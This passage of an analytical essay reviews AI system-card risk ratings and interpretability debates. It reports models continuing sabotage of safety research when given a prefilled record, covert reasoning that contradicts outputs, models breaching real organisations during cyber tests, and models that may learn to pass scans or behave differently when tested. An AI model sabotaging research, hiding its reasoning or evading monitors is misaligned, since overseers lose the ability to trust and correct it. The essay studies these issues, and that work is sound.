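The "seven times" figure also depends on which version of Mythos Preview and which test serve as the baseline. In April, external testers ran a similar test on two unreleased versions. The first continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the second in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. The institute's 2% figure comes from testing the released version with newer methods for making scenarios realistic. If the baseline were 7%, Mythos 5 would be only twice as likely to continue, though the tests differ too much for that to be a proper comparison.

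The institute still considers the result noteworthy. A tendency to continue sabotage would be dangerous if a model drifted into it through small steps. One misbehaving copy might also influence others by passing on a record of what it had done. Models that continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in other settings, though the institute says this is unclear. When Mythos 5 continued sabotage from a record that included reasoning, its own reasoning was inconsistent with its outputs 69% of the time, which the institute treats as covert behaviour. The rate for Mythos Preview was almost the same.

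Simula is partly right about the headline. Anthropic's executive summary describes Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 on alignment and doesn't mention this test. The list of key findings does include it, under a heading that describes the model as "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefilling, which understates a rise from 1% to 14%. But Anthropic also published the institute's conclusions at length, including the unfavourable ones, and Simula could not have quoted its figure without them.

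The summary could have reported the result in two sentences: "In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 did not sabotage safety research unprompted. When testers inserted a record of sabotage already under way, the model continued it in 14% of cases, compared with 1% to 2% for three earlier models." Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem common to the leading developers.

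### What makes the risk acceptable?

Even perfect knowledge of a model's tendencies would not settle how much risk it poses. In its risk update, Anthropic considers separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite the company's monitoring and security. In symbols,

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

A developer could therefore justify a rating of "very low" with a trustworthy model, strong controls, or some of both. A reader who sees only the rating can't tell how much each contributes.

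The assessment also covers only one kind of risk, which is that a model acts on its own inside a powerful organisation and makes a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by corrupting safety research, hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of future models. It excludes deliberate misuse by people and honest mistakes by the model, so a model could regularly delete a colleague's work and still be rated "very low" risk. Customers deciding whether to trust Mythos Preview with their own systems will learn more from the advice in the system card, where Anthropic urges them not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

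The controls also had problems. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It doesn't believe they pose a significant risk with a model of this capability, but says they reflect a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future models". The same warning appears beside the April verdict, but these errors give it a more concrete basis.

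Anthropic decided to give partners access partly because it judged that the model's potential benefits, especially for defending software against attack, justified risks that seemed manageable. Someone could accept every test result in the card and still disagree with that judgement.

Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 differently in two parts of the same document. It described the risk as "low" in the executive summary, but as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" in the detailed section, where it said that this was unchanged from earlier assessments. Without a stated range of probabilities for each phrase, readers can't tell whether the difference was deliberate.

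### Breaches during tests

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Developers often run such evaluations by telling a model to attack an artificial target. A model that mistook a real organisation for part of the exercise would have been trying to follow its instructions. The breaches alone don't show that the models had hostile goals, or that the comparisons with earlier models were wrong. They would be stronger evidence against the verdicts on alignment if the models had good reason to think the targets were real and continued anyway.

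The breaches are more direct evidence about the controls. Anthropic had included the isolation of its test environments among the security measures behind its April rating. In these evaluations the isolation failed, and people outside the company were affected. An assessment that multiplies a small chance of an attempt by a small chance of success is too optimistic if either figure is too low. The breaches were a reason to raise the estimated chance of success, even for a model whose tendencies had not changed.

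In the system card for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raises its alignment risk rating from very low to low. It attributes the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Greater uncertainty is a good reason to raise a risk rating, even if the newer models behave no worse than the old ones. The change also suggests that the earlier rating depended partly on not knowing about the incidents.

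The new card is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on LessWrong, so many readers will probably rely on its summary. Readers who relied on the summary in June had already seen the risk described as "low", and would have had trouble telling that the rating had got worse.

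## What have executives and investors said about how well AI is understood?

Few legislators will read a 200-page system card, but many receive letters and testimony about AI from people in the industry. Executives and investors also discuss AI in interviews and essays, where they aren't expected to present evidence as a researcher would. Some have greatly overstated how well AI models are understood, and some of their critics greatly understate it.

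### The problem that investors called solved

In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden a letter about AI policy. People who want safety rules for AI often call models "black boxes", because nobody can follow the reasoning behind their answers. The firm wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and later told the UK Parliament the same. It didn't specify the advancements, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The letter's signers included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen.

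Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the claim to the US Senate in December 2023. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, wrote that recent advances by the industry "have now solved" the black box problem. He named no paper, method or model in that sentence, though he had begun the statement by complaining that people who predict disaster offer "minimal or no data" and asking for decisions based on facts. The senators also heard from Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

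Casado's defense of open-source AI depends on his claim, made in half a sentence, that the black-box problem has been solved. He argues that when code is public, thousands or even millions of people can search every line for flaws. But a developer who releases a language model publishes its weights, and nobody can read those for flaws as a programmer reads code. The usual case for open-source software therefore applies to AI models only if somebody has solved that problem.

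Casado could have made a weaker argument for openness without it. Public weights let outsiders run white-box experiments, and most independent tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) used open models. Many of those tests found the tools less informative than they had seemed. Such findings are a benefit of openness, but a different one from the benefit Casado had in mind.

The claim was false when the firm made it. At the time, Anthropic's latest sparse autoencoder (SAE) study covered a single-layer network, and OpenAI had explained very few of the neurons in its old GPT-2 XL model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Carmack said that he hadn't proofread the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado also admitted under questioning that it wasn't true. If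 Anyone Builds It found no sign that the firm or anyone who signed the letter had corrected the record with either government.

Andreessen Horowitz also reused its text. In the firm's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry, the passage on national security closely follows Casado's, with Britain and the West in place of the United States. Through this kind of reuse, a false sentence in a first draft could reach the White House, the Senate and Parliament without anyone checking it again. The firm could accurately have written that researchers had found some readable patterns in small language models and that open weights would let more people look for them, but that would have been less useful to it.

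### Did careful researchers help to cause the mistake?

On 21 May 2024, the day Anthropic published its paper on millions of features, Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT who posts as scasper, partly blamed Anthropic for such claims in *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024). He thought the paper was full of brilliant experiments, but he was starting to suspect that practical safety explained Anthropic's approach less well than "safety washing", which means presenting research as safety work for the sake of appearances.

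Sixteen days earlier, Casper had listed ten things the paper might achieve and given each a probability p. By his reckoning it achieved the first three and none of the others. He scored the paper by adding 1 − p for everything it achieved and subtracting p for everything it didn't. With three achievements, this comes to

3 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) = −0.74

so his ten probabilities must have added up to 3.74. He had expected between three and four achievements and got three. That is a small disappointment, and he noted himself that everything he had thought more likely than not did happen. The number adds little to his case.

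Casper's stronger complaint was that the paper relied on chosen examples and didn't show that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could. Yet it contained sweeping sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". He called these motte-and-bailey claims, bold statements whose makers can retreat to a modest reading when someone objects. He also complained that Anthropic bypasses peer review and that its staff promote every new result in much the same words. To him, this publicity seemed to have led to the claim, in a policy memo, that researchers had solved interpretability.

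Cody Rushing, a commenter, thought this referred to Andreessen Horowitz's sentence and called the criticism unfair. Rushing agreed that Anthropic had overstated how useful its work was, but pointed out that it had never come close to calling the problem solved. According to the new paper, it was unclear whether its measurements captured "the fundamental thing we care about". Nanda agreed with Rushing and wrote more bluntly that Andreessen Horowitz was telling governments bald-faced lies and had not been misled by Anthropic's hype.

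Casper accepted these points as "basically fair". But he still thought that somebody has to ask where officials get such a belief, and that general statements about interpretable features contribute to it.

Andreessen Horowitz made its claim in 2023, so the 2024 paper can't have caused it. Anthropic's publicity from October 2023 could have, but it concerned the single-layer network, and the firm cited no research. To show that the publicity was responsible, Casper would need evidence that the firm relied on it, or that more cautious publicity would have led the firm to write something else. Nanda's accusation also goes beyond the evidence. Casado's admission shows that he came to accept that the statement was false, but not that he knew it at the time, and Carmack's account of his own part suggests carelessness.

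Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, criticized Anthropic for reasons that don't depend on the investors. He thought other people systematically overrated the team's work, that the team could do something about this, and that overrating was especially bad in a field that aims to detect subtle and dangerous failures. Another commenter suggested that researchers should write defensively, with hostile readers in mind, but conceded that this takes effort. It would have taken little effort here, since "In one large model, most of the features we examined closely were interpretable" is hardly longer than the sentence Casper objected to and is much harder to misuse.

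One commenter defended hype by arguing that it attracts criticism. This argument has some support, since researchers published several critical tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) within about a year. But these were technical papers, which probably reached few of the people who had read about the original discovery in the news.

### From an X-ray to an MRI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Time in 2024 that the steering experiments suggested "we're starting to make progress" on something like an X-ray or MRI scan of a model. He said developers could so far only talk to a model and see what it did, and he wanted to look inside it, "like scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone".

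The comparison doesn't fit the experiments he was describing. An MRI scan observes a brain without changing what it does, whereas Anthropic's researchers had forced features far above their normal levels. That is closer to a surgeon stimulating a spot on the brain and watching the patient's hand twitch. The surgeon learns what the spot can do, but not whether the patient is ill. Another difference is that doctors can diagnose from scans because they have seen scans of many people known to be healthy or sick. Researchers have no comparable collection of commercial models known to be honest or deceitful.

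In his April 2025 essay, Amodei likened steering to "zapping a precise part of someone's brain", but described "MRI for AI" as the goal of the whole field. He moves quickly between what researchers had done, what he expected, what his company was aiming for and what he hoped for in the long run.

| Kind of statement | What Amodei wrote | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet | An SAE of about 34 million features, of which about 12 million were ever active in a large sample |
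| Report | Researchers can now trace a model's thoughts | A small number of circuits, which people found by hand |
| Forecast | A reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years | His reading of the current trend, on which he "would bet strongly" |
| Company goal | By 2027, "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" | A decision to invest more, with no stated test of success |
| Hope | A scan that finds lying, power-seeking and weaknesses to manipulation | He calls it a "long-run aspiration" |

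Amodei acknowledges that much about models is still not understood. He writes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 12 million features would be little more than 1% of them, and he expects a model to contain millions of circuits. His example of tracing a thought is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". But near the end of the essay he writes that a year earlier nobody could trace the thoughts of a neural network and that "today we can", which a reader could easily take to mean thoughts in general. A month before the essay, Anthropic had written that it didn't understand how models do most of what they do.

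His dates also fit badly with one of his policy proposals. He thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and reliable scanning between 2030 and 2035. He argues that restricting chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, that they could spend part of it on interpretability, and that this might decide whether the scan works in time. But two extra years would delay such systems only to 2029 on those dates, which is still before he expects reliable scanning. The argument works if powerful AI arrives later than his earliest date or if interpretability advances faster than he forecast. The 2027 goal assumes something like that faster progress.

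That goal is hard to check because Amodei doesn't define "reliably", "most" or "problems". Suppose models can have ten equally common kinds of problem, and a tool detects six kinds 90% of the time and never detects the other four. The tool would reliably detect most kinds of problem but miss 46% of all problems (1 − 0.6 × 0.9), and the kinds it never detects might include deception.

No tool in the published evidence up to late 2026 reaches even that level. The best reported white-box method succeeded less than half the time on AuditBench's planted behaviours. White-box monitoring before release has picked out some troubling transcripts, but nobody knows how many it missed. A great deal has to change, whether "by 2027" means the beginning or the end of that year.

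Amodei imagines developers scanning a model, treating it and scanning it again, as a doctor would with a patient. In a footnote he warns against training a model directly on what interpretability tools detect, or using the scan too often to decide how to change the training, because the scan would then stop being an independent check. The medical comparison is weaker here because repeated scans don't make a tumour harder to detect, whereas a model can learn to pass its scans while the problem remains, as with repeated alignment tests. The footnote limits how often developers can follow the routine in the main text, so the warning should have appeared there too.

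Amodei doesn't want governments to require such scans yet, because nobody could say what the law should demand. He asks instead that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release, which is sensible given what is known now. He also writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, so he has a business interest in the science he describes.

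### Is the scan the right thing to build?

Neel Nanda disagreed in a 2025 essay titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. His objection is to "reliably", a word Anthropic also uses in its goal. Nanda still thinks the tools are useful, including for audits, but he wants developers to use them along with other methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. In his interview with Wiblin, he called such monitoring very convenient but very fragile, since developers could easily do something that made the reasoning impossible to monitor.

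In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott object to the research programme itself. They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule. An advanced model fills terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte, a billionth of the size. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, they suggest, developers could have built a far smaller model. They also argue that any summary will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

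This is a good argument against trying to explain everything a model does, a goal Google DeepMind's team has also given up. It is weaker against Amodei's 2027 goal, because detecting a problem may require much less than a full explanation. But the point about unusual cases still applies to detectors. For example, the SAE probes did poorly when researchers changed the data.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that none of the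 field's findings "have stood the test of time" and that the returns are "roughly nonexistent".

The examples are fair, but the conclusion is too strong. The steering results of 2024 have held up, and a few months after the essay appeared, Anthropic cast doubt on Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect test score by subtracting one direction from its activations. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering in place of circuits. It works with broad patterns of activity across many neurons, and Anthropic's result supports their recommendation because the direction it subtracted was one of these patterns. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but simple directions have so far been more useful in system cards than detailed mechanisms.

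The two approaches may be less opposed than the essay suggests. A reader called John replied with results from a small Llama model that his team had fine-tuned on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. When they removed 15 features one at a time, 13 of the removals barely affected the model's predictions. They then looked for features that were often active together and found five groups, three of which had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature. These results come from a comment under an article and cover only one small model, but they suggest researchers could find broad patterns with the tools Hendrycks and Hiscott distrust.

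They end by arguing that Amodei's MRI comparison supports their own view. An MRI scan shows blood flow in regions of the brain and can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron, so they say a real "MRI for AI" would resemble representation engineering more than a circuit diagram. They are right about MRI scans, but the comparison doesn't show which research will work.

### "No idea"

In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, acknowledged that the field doesn't understand current AI systems, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did the same in 2025. Altman, whose company built GPT-4, was claiming less knowledge of such models than an investment firm had claimed for the industry in 2023. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

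Admissions like these are easy to exaggerate. Amodei wrote that when a model summarises a document, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it chooses certain words over others. Dropping "at a specific or precise level" would turn this into a claim of complete ignorance. The title of the online post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* has no such qualification. The post recommends spreading the message "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes", on the grounds that the public takes in about five words at a time and that greater concern would help the case for regulation. Andreessen Horowitz had instead overstated how well AI is understood, to argue against regulation.

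Some of the best evidence against "no idea" comes from people who almost say it themselves. The page on If Anyone Builds It answers "No" to the question in its title. Further down, Yudkowsky describes a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab. At the time, language models commonly said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce had recorded which texts most strongly activated each position in a small Llama model, and had another AI summarise the results in English. When the model got the comparison wrong, some of the positions most active on the word "bigger" had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity connected with dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

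Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. Both reactions seem right. The demonstration partly explains one mistake by one small model. It doesn't show whether the same suppression would correct other mistakes about decimals or spoil answers about dates. But designing the suppression required some idea of how the model worked.

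Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, as their standard for understanding. Its engineers could say what every number inside it meant. By that standard their "No" is correct, since nobody can do this for even one large language model. They also guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be, and that it has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding Deep Blue's builders had. They admit that they didn't calculate the second figure but stand by it. Understanding has no agreed unit, so these fractions express how pessimistic they are rather than a measurement.

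People who can't build something may still know enough to predict or repair some of what it does. Nobody could build a human liver, for example, but doctors know a great deal about livers. Some people defend "no idea" by arguing that nobody alive could write by hand the algorithms a large model has learned, but being able to build something is a demanding test of understanding.

Claims of total ignorance can also excuse companies from answering questions about things they do know. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*, Amodei's admission is accurate for the connections between neurons, but people do understand other parts of an AI system. Developers choose the training data, write the model's instructions and decide which tests to run. When Claude answered English questions in Russian, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the cause by searching their own training data. *When the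 “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message* is harsher, charging that AI companies invoke the black box whenever they would prefer not to answer with evidence. That motive is hard to prove, but when a company says it doesn't know something, it is worth asking whether nobody can find the answer or the company hasn't looked.

Not knowing how something works also doesn't prove that it is dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they could see its effects on patients. Tests of a model's behaviour provide similar evidence, but a model, unlike aspirin, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

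Wiblin introduces his interview with Nanda by writing that nobody knows how AIs think or why they do what they do, then corrects himself: "Or at least, we don't know much." The correction is accurate, and it is short enough for a public that takes in only a few words at a time.
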